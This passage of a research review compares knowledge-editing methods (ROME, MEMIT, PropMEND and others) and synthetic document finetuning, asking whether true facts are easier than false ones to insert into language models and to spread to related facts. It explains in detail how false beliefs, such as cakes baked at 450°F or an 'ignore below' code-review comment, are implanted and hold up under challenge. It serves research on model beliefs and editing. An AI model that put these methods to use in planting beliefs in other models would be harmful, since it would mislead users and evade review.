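| Fine-tuning with capped changes (FT-L) | 56.30 | 53.82 | 66.70 |
| Fine-tuning on the answer text (FT-M) | 100.00 | 99.98 | 100.00 |
| LoRA | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| MEMIT | 97.10 | 95.86 | 94.68 |
| ROME | 97.37 | 96.86 | 95.91 |

The unedited model already had 47.40% of the answers on recent facts right. FT-L raised this to 56.30%, a net gain equal to about a sixth of the answers that had been wrong.

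Huang and colleagues built HalluEditBench to test edits that correct a model's actual errors. They took 143,557 subject-relation-object triples from Wikidata on 26 topics and dropped those with more than one valid object. Canada, for example, has diplomatic relations with many countries, so a model that names an unexpected one hasn't made an error. They turned the remaining triples into questions and kept the ones each model answered wrongly. This produced 12,619 errors for Llama 2 7B, 13,210 for Llama 3 8B and 14,366 for Mistral 7B v0.3, from which they sampled about 2,000 per model.

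The benchmark scores an edited model in five ways. Efficacy is accuracy on the original question, so it is 0% before the edit. Generalization is accuracy on rephrased, yes-or-no, multiple-choice and reversed versions of that question. Portability is accuracy on questions that depend on the new fact through chains of up to six steps, and most editing methods lowered it. Locality is the share of answers to other questions about the same subject that stay unchanged. Robustness measures whether the model keeps the corrected answer when a user repeatedly objects, for up to ten turns.

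On these verified errors, FT-M's efficacy was only around 60% for Llama 2 7B and Mistral, and MEMIT's fell similarly. The two best methods left the original weights unchanged. One puts the new fact in the prompt, and the other, GRACE, stores corrections in a separate lookup table.

FT-M's score of 100% on the older benchmarks means that it fixed every answer Llama 2 had got wrong there, so the drop to 60% can't be explained by those benchmarks including facts the model already knew. Either the new errors are harder to correct, perhaps because the right answers are more obscure, or the two sets of tests count success differently.

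The scoring could matter a great deal. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) made 1,000 edits at once with MEND, a method in which a second network converts the usual training update into an edit. By the lenient standard, under which the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one, 51.5% of the edits worked. When the model had to write the new answer within 50 tokens without also writing the old one, 1.8% did. This gap of about 50 points is bigger than the whole drop in FT-M's score, so comparing success rates for corrections and corruptions across studies requires checking how each was scored.

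HalluEditBench also shows that a model can get a question wrong without consistently holding a false belief. The benchmark uses only questions that the unedited models got wrong, but those models answered some rephrased versions correctly. In those cases, the model had some access to the true answer, and an edit may have needed only to make it give that answer more consistently. Even so, every weight-editing method in the study either improved accuracy on the rephrased questions only slightly or reduced it.

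The side effects were large. On Llama 3 8B and Mistral, every weight-editing method except FT-M left fewer than 40% of the locality answers unchanged. Robustness depended heavily on the model. On Llama 2 7B, every method's corrections quickly failed under objections, while ROME's and MEMIT's corrections on the other two models held nearly steady for ten turns. HalluEditBench contains no corruptions, so it has no matching figures to compare with these results. The questions that Huang and colleagues discarded because the models answered them correctly would be a good source of corruptions.

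### Edited models that write an answer and then reject it

An edit can have a high success rate even if the model has only learned to associate words, as the negation results for Qwen2.5 suggested. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* repeats the test on a second model, Llama 3 8B, with nine locate-then-edit methods and four datasets, and finds a similar pattern on most of the datasets. After MEMIT edits of the form "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English", the model gave the edited answer to 98.2% of the plain questions and 69.4% of the negated ones. When the edit was the negated sentence ("is not English"), the model still answered 81.5% of the plain questions with "English" or its equivalent.

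The study concludes that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets, but WikiCounterfact is a partial exception, because the word "not" had some effect there. MEMIT's edited answer appeared in reply to 77.5% of plain questions and only 6.2% of negated ones, and the other eight methods show a similar gap. This gap isn't evidence of full understanding, since negated edits still produced the forbidden answer to 43.6% of plain questions. It may also mean only that the model continued these particular sentences with some other word.

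The tables also give no scores for the unedited models, and some models mishandle negation without any editing. *Represented but misread* (2026) asked several models to judge negated statements about cities and countries. Classifiers trained on the models' activations separated the true statements from the false ones perfectly. But the answers of the base model OLMo 2 followed the truth only weakly, and those of the base model Apertus tended to contradict it. Supervised fine-tuning fixed both, and the base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 made no such errors. Since the editing study used fine-tuned models, a general difficulty with negation is probably not the main cause of its results. A control with facts the models learned in pretraining would show whether it is.

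The study's other test, which doesn't use negation, gives the model the edited claim as a statement and asks for a one-word answer, "True" or "False". Qwen2.5 7B, edited with MEMIT on CounterFact, wrote the new answer in 93.4% of cases but answered "True" in only 37.3%. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 98.2% and 64.6%. A model hasn't adopted the claim that Darrieux's mother tongue is English if it writes this but answers "False" when asked directly.

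The low accuracy partly reflects which cases the test counts. It excludes claims that the model called true both before and after the edit, which is reasonable because those edits changed nothing. But it includes claims that went from true to false, so edits to claims the model already accepted can lower the score but can't raise it. The models had also received 2,000 edits, in batches of 100, by the time of the test. A single edit might leave the model's judgement more consistent with its output.

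### True or merely unlikely

This study never sets out to compare corrections with corruptions. Its own running example blurs them: it describes "French" as incorrect old knowledge to be replaced with "English", though Darrieux was in fact French. But two of its datasets differ in just this respect. CounterFact's targets are false, while zsRE's are real answers, such as that the engineer Watts Humphrey attended the Illinois Institute of Technology. The same nine methods therefore inserted false answers and true ones into the same two models. The ranges across methods, in percent, are:

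| Model and test | False targets (CounterFact) | True targets (zsRE) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B writes the new answer | 95.6–98.4 | 93.6–96.4 |
| Llama 3 8B calls the claim true | 46.1–76.5 | 60.0–70.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B writes the new answer | 65.0–93.5 | 62.8–96.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B calls the claim true | 27.0–37.3 | 45.6–55.4 |

On the first test, false targets did slightly better with all nine methods on Llama, even though zsRE's true targets had an advantage, since a model may already give a true answer before the edit. On Qwen, true targets did better with six of the nine methods.

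The second test is more informative because it excludes claims that the model accepted all along. Most of the remaining claims should be ones it had called false before the edit. For zsRE, these are close to real corrections. Qwen accepted the true claims more often with every method, by 11.5 to 25.5 percentage points. Llama accepted them more often with four methods and less often with five.

The Qwen result is the best evidence in this literature that corrections might take hold more easily than corruptions, but I would not put much weight on it because the datasets differ in topic, wording and how obscure their subjects are. A model that has seen little text about Watts Humphrey may reject a true claim about him with little confidence, while it rejects a false claim about a famous actress with high confidence.

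The starting probability still matters when all the edits being compared are false. Ge and colleagues also built a set of 198 false edits about categories. Half are narrow, such as making a British Shorthair a kind of dog, and half are broad, such as making a cat a kind of plant. All three of their models assigned lower probability to the broad claims on average. With fine-tuning on the two GPT-2 models, the correlation between a claim's improbability before and after the edit was 0.86 or higher. With ROME and MEMIT on the larger GPT-J, there was no significant correlation, so a forceful enough method may override the starting probability.

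They also checked whether the old answer's probability mattered and found no significant link in early tests. Hase and colleagues similarly found in 2021 that how consistently a model held a belief across paraphrases did not predict whether an edit to it would succeed. Both findings count against the idea that corruptions fail because the true answer is strongly held. They are less surprising than they sound, because the old answer's probability varies much less than the new one's. When a model is fairly sure of its answer, that answer's probability might range from 0.3 to 0.9, a difference of 1.1 nats, while the new answer can start anywhere from a close second to one in a million. A false answer that was already among the model's runners-up can therefore be easy to insert, while an arbitrary one may be harder to insert than a correction.

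A fact's position in a hierarchy also affects how easily it can be edited. *KnowledgeSmith* (2025) arranged facts in hierarchies and edited them with MEND. Facts at the bottom were nearly always the easiest to change. In biology, with the smallest training set, accuracy was 42.1% at the bottom and 35.2% at the top. A set of corrections about obscure people and a set of corruptions about continents would also differ in their positions in the hierarchy.

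Direct comparisons on newer models are rare. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* comes closest, although it trains models to accept any facts inside a special tag in the prompt, so the weights don't store each fact separately. It uses a readout of the model's activations that rises when a statement registers as false. In the original model, the readout averaged 0.534 for false facts and 0.007 for true ones. Training on documents nearly removed this difference, with averages of 0.013 for tagged false facts and 0.010 for tagged true ones. A readout fitted separately to each trained model gave the same result, which makes it less likely that training had broken the measurement.

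The evidence so far suggests that corrections are harder when the model assigns the right answer a low probability, but there is no sign that being true makes an answer harder to insert. Whether truth helps is still open, because no study here has varied truth while holding prior probability fixed. A study could do this by finding, for each question a model gets wrong, a false answer with the same probability as the true one, and inserting each into a fresh copy of the model. For example, if a model names Frankfurt as the capital of Germany and assigns Berlin and Hamburg a probability of 0.01 each, both edits have to replace the same answer from the same starting probability. If the true answers replaced the old ones more often over a few thousand such pairs, corrections would have an advantage that their low starting probabilities have been hiding.

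## How far single-fact edits reach related facts

Even if true and false answers are equally easy to insert, they could differ in how far they spread. The RippleEdits and MQuAKE benchmarks each contain both real and invented facts, so their published scores allow a rough comparison.

### One edit and six kinds of question

One edit in RippleEdits gives the musician Prince a new sibling, a member of parliament named Nicholas Carminowe. Cohen and colleagues use it to illustrate the benchmark's six kinds of test question:

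| Kind of question | Example | Answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who are Carminowe's siblings? | Prince is now one of them |
| Compositionality I | What do Prince's siblings do? | One is a member of parliament |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe is now one of them |
| Subject aliasing | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Carminowe is now one of them |
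| Preservation | Who is Prince's other sibling? | Still Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | Still Mattie Shaw |

Subject aliasing only swaps one name for another, so it is closer to a paraphrase test than a test of spread. Preservation and relation specificity check whether an edit leaves other answers unchanged.

Even in this example the answer key is debatable. Prince keeps his mother in the illustration, but Cohen and colleagues also describe a rule that siblings share a mother, which would give him Carminowe's. Either answer could be right, since the two might be half-brothers. This is another instance of the problem of many possible worlds, which mostly affects false edits.

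### Real and invented facts in RippleEdits

The Recent subset contains 2,000 true facts, which Cohen and colleagues sampled from Wikidata entries that changed in the 250 days after July 2022. A new Wikidata entry can record an old fact, so the model may already know some of them. The Random and Popular subsets contain 1,000 false facts each. Cohen and colleagues made these by replacing the object of a real fact with another of the same type, such as Paris with London as the capital of France. The Popular edits concern subjects with some of Wikipedia's most viewed pages.

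Cohen and colleagues tested ROME on four models (GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and LLaMA 7B), MEMIT on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and MEND on GPT-2 XL. The table averages their accuracy scores, in percent, over these seven combinations of method and model. For the last column, Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, counted how often the answer to a question appears word for word in the edit, with the three subsets pooled.

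| Kind of question | Recent (true) | Random (false) | Popular (false) | Answer appears in the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 21.1 | 56.7 | 15.6 | 55.2 |
| Compositionality I | 36.6 | 34.3 | 37.0 | 11.7 |
| Compositionality II | 47.4 | 44.8 | 21.6 | 100 |
| Subject aliasing | 91.1 | 95.9 | 99.8 | 100 |
| Preservation | 99.1 | 18.5 | 99.9 | 81.9 |
| Relation specificity | 58.0 | 39.2 | 26.1 | 3.2 |
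| Average of the six | 58.9 | 48.2 | 50.0 | |

True edits have the highest average overall and in each of the seven combinations, but much of that lead comes from answers that should stay the same. On the three tests that require a different fact to change (logical generalization and both kinds of compositionality), true edits average 35.0%, Random edits 45.3% and Popular edits 24.7%. The Random and Popular edits are both false, and the true edits fall halfway between them, so something other than truth must produce most of these differences.

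Copying is one possible explanation. The edit contains the answer to every Compositionality II question, so a model that produced "Nicholas Carminowe" whenever Prince came up would score well. Compositionality I is much harder to pass by copying, and the three averages there are within three points of each other. Individual models vary much more. With ROME, true edits led by 10 to 12 points on LLaMA but trailed by 11 to 15 points on GPT-J.

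The questions also differ in difficulty. Cohen and colleagues ran a version of the test that leaves the weights unchanged and asks the model in the prompt to imagine that the new fact holds. On logical generalization, all three models tested did best on Random edits and worst on Popular ones, the same order as with weight edits. On Compositionality II, the order again matched that of weight edits, with Recent first and Popular last. These gaps therefore probably come from the questions rather than from how well true and false facts were stored in the weights.

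On relation specificity, by contrast, true edits disturbed other facts about the subject least in all seven combinations, and this order disappeared when the new fact was only in the prompt. That fits the prediction that true edits do less damage. It also fits a simpler explanation, that many Recent edits add a fact the model lacked, while most Random and Popular edits overwrite an existing one. The two false subsets differ by 13 points on this measure, and the famous subjects fare worse, as we would expect if overwriting a well-established fact takes a larger change to the weights.

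The subsets also differ in how popular their subjects are. The Wikipedia page of an average Popular subject gets about 7,400 views a day, compared with 190 for Recent and 68 for Random. Cohen and colleagues also score only the edits that succeeded, and only the questions whose supporting facts the model already knew. On the four models whose weights were edited, these filters excluded 51% to 60% of the true edits but only 17% to 31% of the false ones, so the remaining true edits may have been unusually easy.

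Whether an edit is true could therefore explain very little of the differences in spread, at most part of the 19-point gap in relation specificity between Recent and Random edits. These two groups are the most comparable because both mostly concern obscure subjects.

### Real updates in MQuAKE

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests whether edits spread by asking questions that link two to four facts. If an edit replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak as prime minister, for example, the model should also change its answer about who is married to the British prime minister. The benchmark's counterfactual set, MQuAKE-CF, starts from chains of real facts and swaps in random objects. In one case, the edits say that James Watt created the film WALL-E and that the University of Glasgow, where he worked, has its headquarters in Beijing. The model should then say that the employer of WALL-E's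 creator is based in Beijing, instead of the original answer, Emeryville, the home of Pixar. The other set, MQuAKE-T, uses real changes between the April 2021 and April 2023 versions of Wikidata.

After MEMIT edits on the counterfactual set, GPT-J recalled 96.2% of the new facts, and in 91.3% of cases it could recall every fact in the chain. But it answered only 7.0% of the questions that required linking those facts, even though Zhong and colleagues asked each question in three phrasings and gave credit if any one answer was right. With ROME edits, it answered 7.4%, or 19.9% when it reasoned step by step. Before editing, it gave the correct original answer to 40.5% of the questions, so a general weakness at linking facts explains only part of the failure.

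Comparing the two sets should be fairer than comparing the subsets of RippleEdits. In both, Zhong and colleagues kept only chains of facts that GPT-J could recall, so true and false edits alike replace something the model knew. They found that editing methods failed badly on the benchmark's linked questions, so making the edits true clearly doesn't solve the problem. But any gap between the sets would still be hard to attribute to truth:

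| | MQuAKE-CF, 3,000-case sample | MQuAKE-T |
|---|---|---|
| Edits per case | 1 to 4 | 1 |
| Questions that link two facts | 33% | 76% |
| Kinds of relation edited | Up to 37 | 6, all about who holds a position |
| New answer | Random object of a suitable type | The real successor |

*Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) sets out the case counts, which favour the true edits. The model's existing associations favour them too. A new prime minister is usually a politician whom the model already associates with the country, whereas James Watt has no connection with WALL-E. The full counterfactual set includes 2,454 questions that link two facts and involve one edit. Researchers could make a better comparison from the same data by comparing those about holders of a position with the 1,421 two-fact questions in MQuAKE-T.

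The false edits also conflict with each other. According to *DeepEdit* (2024), inserting all 3,000 counterfactual cases together makes 998 of the expected answers wrong, because an edit from one case changes a fact that another case relies on. Zhong and colleagues replaced the sample in September 2024 to fix this. Updates from a single later version of Wikidata should rarely conflict, because they all describe the world at the same time. In older tests that insert many facts at once, false edits could therefore have scored worse because of errors in the answer key, regardless of how well the model handled each edit.

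### Higher scores since 2025

Liu and colleagues tried to train an editing method to produce spread. They built on MEND, which trains its second network to make the edited model answer paraphrases of the new fact. PropMEND trains that network on questions that depend on the new fact instead. These are the scores on RippleEdits for Llama 3.2 1B, in percent, on questions about things the edit should change:

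| Method | Answer appears in the edit | Answer does not appear |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 11.6 | 9.2 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 76.0 | 7.8 |
| MEND | 64.5 | 8.2 |
| MEMIT | 17.0 | 12.7 |
| PropMEND | 75.7 | 22.4 |
| New fact in the prompt | 36.7 | 22.4 |

Fine-tuning raised the score by 64 points on questions where the model could repeat part of the edit, but lowered it slightly where the model couldn't. On these harder questions, PropMEND more than doubled the unedited model's score and matched the result of putting the fact in the prompt. Liu and colleagues pooled the Recent, Random and Popular edits, so their scores don't show whether true edits spread differently from false ones. Splitting the 22.4% by subset would be an easy way to compare the two while avoiding most of the copying.

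A model this small doesn't know many of the obscure facts that RippleEdits questions depend on, so Liu and colleagues built a second test around well-known countries, people and organisations. Each edit describes an invented person or company, such as Adam Jacobson, who was born in the United States, spent most of his adult life in South Korea and retired to China. One question is which currency is used in the country where he was born. On entities and relations from the second network's training data, PropMEND scored 64.0%, slightly better than the 63.1% from putting the fact in the prompt. When both the entities and the relations were new to that network, PropMEND scored 17.7%, compared with 51.9% for the prompt. A much larger second network with more training data raised the first score to 98.5% but the second only to 17.8%. PropMEND seems to have learned to spread edits along familiar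 relations rather than to revise beliefs in general.

The most recent scores are higher, but every method tested was given a set of related facts to edit along with the main one. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods on 839 Popular edits. On Llama 3 8B, logical generalization reached 53.8% with ROME, 60.5% with AlphaEdit and 72.1% with the paper's own method, JNO. Relation specificity was 36.1%, 55.7% and 72.4% respectively. JNO plans the related changes together and skips the roughly 4% of edits that it rates as too risky. The results show that editing a whole neighbourhood of facts works better than it used to, but not whether a single edit spreads through that neighbourhood by itself. They also cover only false edits, since all the Popular facts are invented.

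### Spread through overlapping weights

Whether an edit spreads may depend less on logic than on which weights two facts share. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, measure the overlap with a score they call GradSim:

$$\text{GradSim}(x,y)=\cos\big(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x\mid q_x),\;\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y\mid q_y)\big)$$

Here x is the fact to be edited and y is a related fact. Each has a question q and an original answer a, and θ stands for the model's weights. For each weight, the gradient ∇ gives how much the answer's probability would rise if that weight increased slightly. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

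The cosine between the gradients of two answers' probabilities should predict how much an edit to one affects the other. If a small training step moves the weights by ε times the first gradient, the second answer's probability changes by about ε times the product of the two gradients' lengths and their cosine. For example, if the gradients have lengths 2 and 3 and ε is 0.01, the first answer's probability rises by about 0.04, while the second's rises by about 0.03 if the cosine is 0.5 and stays about the same if it is 0. ROME and MEMIT don't take a plain gradient step, so the argument applies to them only loosely.

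Qin and colleagues nevertheless found a strong correlation between GradSim and spread for both methods on GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, as high as 0.85 in one setting. Their data points form two clusters, which they attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits. Part of the correlation may reflect the difference between the clusters.

Logically contradictory statements can have similar gradients because they use nearly the same words. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The plain and negated statements had very similar gradients, and their probabilities rose almost in proportion. The models also tended to answer "Syria" when asked what language he speaks, and that answer had a higher gradient similarity (GradSim) with the edit than the correct answer, "Arabic". In the bilingual model Baichuan,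 by contrast, the same fact in English and Chinese had a GradSim near zero, and edits in one language mostly failed to reach the other.

In *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) argue that GradSim predicts poorly when edits affect facts in other domains. They applied five editing methods to each of three models and measured how much the answers to 1,000 unedited facts changed. GradSim's rank correlation with these changes ranged from 0.31 to 0.69, which is better than their description suggests. Their alternative, CLaRE, compares the model's internal vectors at the end of each subject's name, and its correlations ranged from 0.70 to 0.92. They chose the 1,000 cases to cover a wide range of effect sizes, which tends to raise correlations.

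Qin and colleagues measured whether related answers moved towards the right new answer, while Baser and colleagues measured the size of any change, right or wrong. CLaRE is therefore better suited to predicting damage than coherent spread. In GPT-J, for instance, Kate Winslet's British citizenship has a CLaRE score above 0.7 with 1,257 other facts out of 11,427, but few of those facts could follow from her citizenship.

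Neither score uses the new answer. GradSim uses the original answers, and CLaRE uses a vector that the model computes before it reaches the answer, so both predict the same spread for a true edit and a false edit to the same fact. The scores could help explain why Recent and Popular edits behave differently, since those edits concern different subjects, but they couldn't explain any advantage that comes from an edit being true.

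### Facts learned as word pairs

The wording of the training text can matter more than the choice of fact. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, invented 20 countries, gave each a capital, and made each capital famous for an animal. They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on plain statements of these facts in ten phrasings, and another on text that conveys them indirectly. For example, a passage might assign the colours red, green and blue to three cities, then say that a country's capital is green.

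Both copies answered every direct question correctly. But when asked which animal a country's capital is famous for, which requires combining two of the new facts, the copy trained on plain statements scored 38.8% and the other scored 92.5%. For Llama 3 70B, the scores were 35.0% and 91.2%. After training on plain statements, the models were also about as likely to name the capital after "is not" as after "is". Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on such statements mainly teaches which words occur together. When they reset the changed weights layer by layer, they found that these word associations depended mostly on the middle layers, while the more usable facts depended on the lowest third.

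All of these facts are fictional, so truth has nothing to do with the 54-point difference. It is larger than any gap between true and false edits in RippleEdits' tests of spread, which means that a fair comparison has to use the same style of text for both. (Indirect mentions may also be one reason that training on documents spreads facts better than a single edit does.)

Truth could still help indirectly. Pretraining text refers to real facts in many roundabout ways, so a true edit may strengthen a usable association that the model has already partly learned. With an arbitrary falsehood, the model has only the edit's own wording to learn from. This advantage would come from earlier exposure, so true facts absent from the training data wouldn't benefit.

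### A small world where the right spread is known

In a 2024 critique, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which they could calculate how each edit should affect related facts. They took people and other entities from Wikidata and made some of their properties depend on others, so that a person's school affects their likely occupation and their birthplace affects their likely citizenship. They then generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences about this world and trained an 83-million-weight transformer on them from scratch. It memorised more than 90% of the 100,000 facts.

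They then fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences, to serve as an ideal reasoner. To estimate where someone studied, it counts the sentences that name each school, adding one to every count so that no school has zero probability. To estimate the person's occupation, it averages over the possible schools:

$$p(o_d\mid s,r_d)=\sum_{o_u}p(o_d\mid r_d,r_u,o_u)\;p(o_u\mid s,r_u)$$

Here, s is the person, r_u and r_d are the relations "educated at" and "occupation", o_u is a possible school, and o_d is a possible occupation. An edit is a batch of new sentences, either 1,000 or just enough to bring the new claim to 95%.

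Suppose there are ten schools, and nine sentences say that someone attended school A. School B then has a probability of 1/19, or about 5%, and it takes 341 new sentences saying B to raise this to 342/360, or 95%. If 60% of B's graduates become politicians, compared with 10% of everyone else, the probability that this person is a politician should rise from about 13% to 57.5%. The Bayesian model assigns a probability to each possible world, so no one has to choose between them.

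Hase and colleagues edited the transformer with LoRA. It gave the new answer to the edited question essentially every time, and its accuracy on facts about other people hardly changed. But its accuracy on dependent facts that should also have changed fell from 97% before the edit to 1% after. The average error in its probabilities for these facts rose from 0.34 to 0.59. In one case, moving Grace Stone Coates to San Salvador University should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the transformer didn't make that change. It didn't even become confident that the edited sentence "is true" when asked in those words.

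This is a clear failure to spread, but the editing method may not be the cause. The transformer could fit its training text by memorising each person's school and occupation separately, without learning that one predicts the other. If so, there would be no reason for an edit to one to change the other. Hase and colleagues saw a similar problem with "and", "or" and "not", whose meanings the transformer apparently never learned. To test whether it had learned the dependency, one could ask it for the occupations of people whose schools appear in the training text but whose occupations don't.

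They didn't compare true edits with false ones, but their testbed would work well for this because it has the right answers for both. A researcher could plant errors about some of the people, then compare edits that correct those errors with edits that add new ones. Matching the edits by the number of new sentences each one needs would control for prior belief.

### Training on the consequences

If an edit doesn't reach the facts that follow from it, a developer can work out those facts first and train the model on them as well. Deductive closure training uses the model itself to find a consistent set of related statements, then trains it on them. Liu and colleagues point out that methods of this kind need a lot of extra text for every inserted fact, which PropMEND was meant to avoid.

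The search should treat true and false claims differently because it relies on the model's own probabilities. In the earlier Space Needle example, four neighbouring facts favoured Seattle over Paris by 11.8 nats. A search starting from the claim about Paris would normally reject it and keep the neighbours. If the developer held the claim fixed, the search would have to reject or replace the neighbours instead, and the model would then train on a revised account of the tower's history. The search would usually accept a true claim and keep its neighbours, but it might just as easily accept a misconception surrounded by related misconceptions.

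As with synthetic documents, better answers after this training could come straight from the training text. A more informative test would run only the search on matched true and false claims, and count how many neighbouring statements must be dropped to accommodate each claim. That would measure how well each claim fits the model's other beliefs before any weights change.

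## How deeply models adopt claims taught through documents

Like deductive closure training, synthetic document finetuning (SDF) trains a model on a claim's consequences, but it uses far more text, about 20 million tokens for a single claim. If a model still handled a false claim differently from a true one after that much training, a shortage of text would be an unlikely explanation. SDF is therefore a good way to look for an effect of truth itself, although Slocum and colleagues designed the main study of it to measure how deeply a model comes to believe a false claim.

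### From one description to 40,000 documents

In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion rights from the state constitution. To teach a model the opposite, Slocum and colleagues began by describing a world in which the amendment passed by 52% to 48%. In that world, high turnout in rural counties and a campaign that spoke of "reasonable restrictions" helped the amendment pass, and a six-week abortion ban took effect immediately.

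These details settle questions that a one-sentence edit leaves open. For example, if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, someone would have to decide whether the length of a year on Earth would change. A false claim could hold in many possible worlds, and the description picks one of them, so there is less doubt about which answers the model should give.

A second language model then turns the description into documents of many types and revises each one. Revision helped mostly by making the documents agree with the description and state its contents more directly. Making them more realistic did little. With the total held at 40,000, models trained on documents written from many different prompts did no better on direct questions than models trained on paraphrases of the description, but they did much better on questions that required indirect reasoning. Zhang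 and colleagues found something similar with their invented countries, where indirect passages gave the model more usable facts than plain statements did.

The short marker in front of each document helps because the training loss excludes it, so the model learns to write about Kansas after seeing the marker rather than everywhere. Without the marker and the added web pages, a model taught false trial results for the drug Relyvrio sometimes mentioned the drug in answers about unrelated subjects. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) uses several of the same claims and finds that training on fewer documents, or mixing in more unrelated text, also weakens the bias towards the claim in the model's activations.

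Models usually start to believe a claim after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and the least plausible claims need the most. One such claim is that programmers widely use an "ignore below" comment to mark code that reviewers should skip. After training on 40,000 different documents, the model followed this claim in 80% of its answers to open questions. When trained for the same number of steps on 2,000 repeated documents, it did so in 50%.

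This procedure works the same way for true and false claims, as does ROME's algebra. Slocum and colleagues found little evidence that models resist false documents by picking up signs that they are unreliable. Replacing invented experts and institutions with real, well-known ones made no difference, and neither did removing them. The researchers also tried beginning every document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. When asked directly, the model easily recognised these documents as false, but training on them inserted all but the egregious claims about as well as without the notice.

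### Cakes at 450°F

Slocum and colleagues inserted 24 claims, one at a time, into Llama 3.3 70B. They sorted the claims by how strongly each conflicts with what the model already knows:

| Group | Claims | Example | Conflict with the model's knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Contradicts basic science or history |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete seals its own cracks by absorbing methane | Sounds plausible but contradicts technical knowledge |
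| Pre-cutoff events | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights in 2022 | Contradicts reports in the training data |
| Post-cutoff events | 5 | Assad's forces crushed the December 2024 uprising | None |

The published list describes one of the post-cutoff events, the June 2025 attacks on Minnesota lawmakers, much as it happened. If the experimenters inserted that version, at least one of the 24 claims is true.

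One egregious claim is that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (232°C) instead of 350°F, and use frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla. The researchers inserted each claim in three ways. For SDF, they trained the model on documents. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions the model receives before a conversation) and used the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, they split the description into single sentences and rewrote each as a change of object, such as changing the best temperature for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F.

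They then tested whether the model would use the claim without being reminded of it. In the downstream tasks, the model might have to write code for a smart oven, and the code should set the oven to 450°F if the model has adopted the claim. For causal implications, they asked about safety rules on temperature in commercial bakeries. For Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations from a few assumptions, they asked how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer fitted the false description or the true one.

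Models with the claim in their prompt and models trained with SDF used it in most of these answers, although less often for egregious claims in the downstream tasks. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly didn't use it. The three questions below, from the published transcripts, illustrate the difference. Two concern the false claim that traders unconsciously favour prices at Fibonacci ratios, and the third concerns the Kansas vote.

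| Question | Prompt | AlphaEdit | SDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue of graduate programmes in psychology and quantitative finance | $23 million; cites the claim | $23.4 million; doesn't cite it | $66 million; cites the claim |
| Should finance students take psychology courses? | Yes; cites the claim | A balance of both; doesn't cite it | Yes; cites the claim |
| How did Kansas vote? (after a warning that the model had learned something false) | Rejected the amendment | Rejected the amendment | Approved it, 52% to 48% |

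These are single answers that the experimenters chose as illustrations, so the exact sums mean little. AlphaEdit was also at a disadvantage because, although it can make many edits at once, each has to be a simple change of object, which suits a detailed story poorly. The experimenters struggled to write sentences that were short enough for AlphaEdit and still made sense on their own, and giving it more versions of each sentence didn't reliably help.

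The high scores for SDF are weaker evidence of spread than they seem. For Fermi estimates, the judge counted an answer as following the false claim only if it included a specific detail such as 450°F, and as following the truth only if it included one such as 350°F. Answers with neither didn't count toward the score. An answer could count as following the false claim by mentioning 450°F and still get the wear on the ovens wrong. In the answer about psychology courses, the SDF model applied details to a new question, but it repeated them from the description, including an invented study of 14 million trades, so it didn't have to work them out.

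The documents were all in English, but the models followed the claims just as often when the experimenters asked in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean. This result is harder to explain as copying. By contrast, single-fact edits to the bilingual model Baichuan mostly failed to transfer between its two languages.

### Beliefs under challenge

The experimenters challenged the claim by telling the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. Models with the claim in their prompt often abandoned it, while SDF models followed it only slightly less than before. When asked what was wrong with a text that stated their claim, SDF models usually missed the error unless the claim was among the least plausible.

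In another test, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the claim for four turns. It objected that such a narrow vote in Kansas was unlikely to have had such immediate legal effects. The SDF model replied that high rural turnout had outweighed the suburbs and that the ban had been ready in advance. The point about rural turnout comes from the description, so SDF had taught the model reasons for the belief as well as the belief itself. In the Space Needle example, a claim about Paris had to outweigh neighbouring facts that favoured Seattle by 11.8 nats. SDF makes this easier by teaching the model new neighbouring facts that favour Paris.

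This worked less well when a claim contradicted a lot of other knowledge. The model trained on inverse-cube gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Using only one of these tests would have led to the wrong conclusion about what the model believed.

More reasoning didn't help models find the errors. Slocum and colleagues taught six false claims to Qwen3-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. In one transcript, the model wrote that 350°F is common advice for cakes, but after nearly 1,000 tokens it still settled on 450°F. Models switched between the true and false claims partway through their reasoning in at most 10% of cases. These switches tended to be towards the truth for egregious claims and towards the falsehood for more plausible ones.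 If a claim's truth were itself what drew models to it, the switches should have favoured the truth in both groups.

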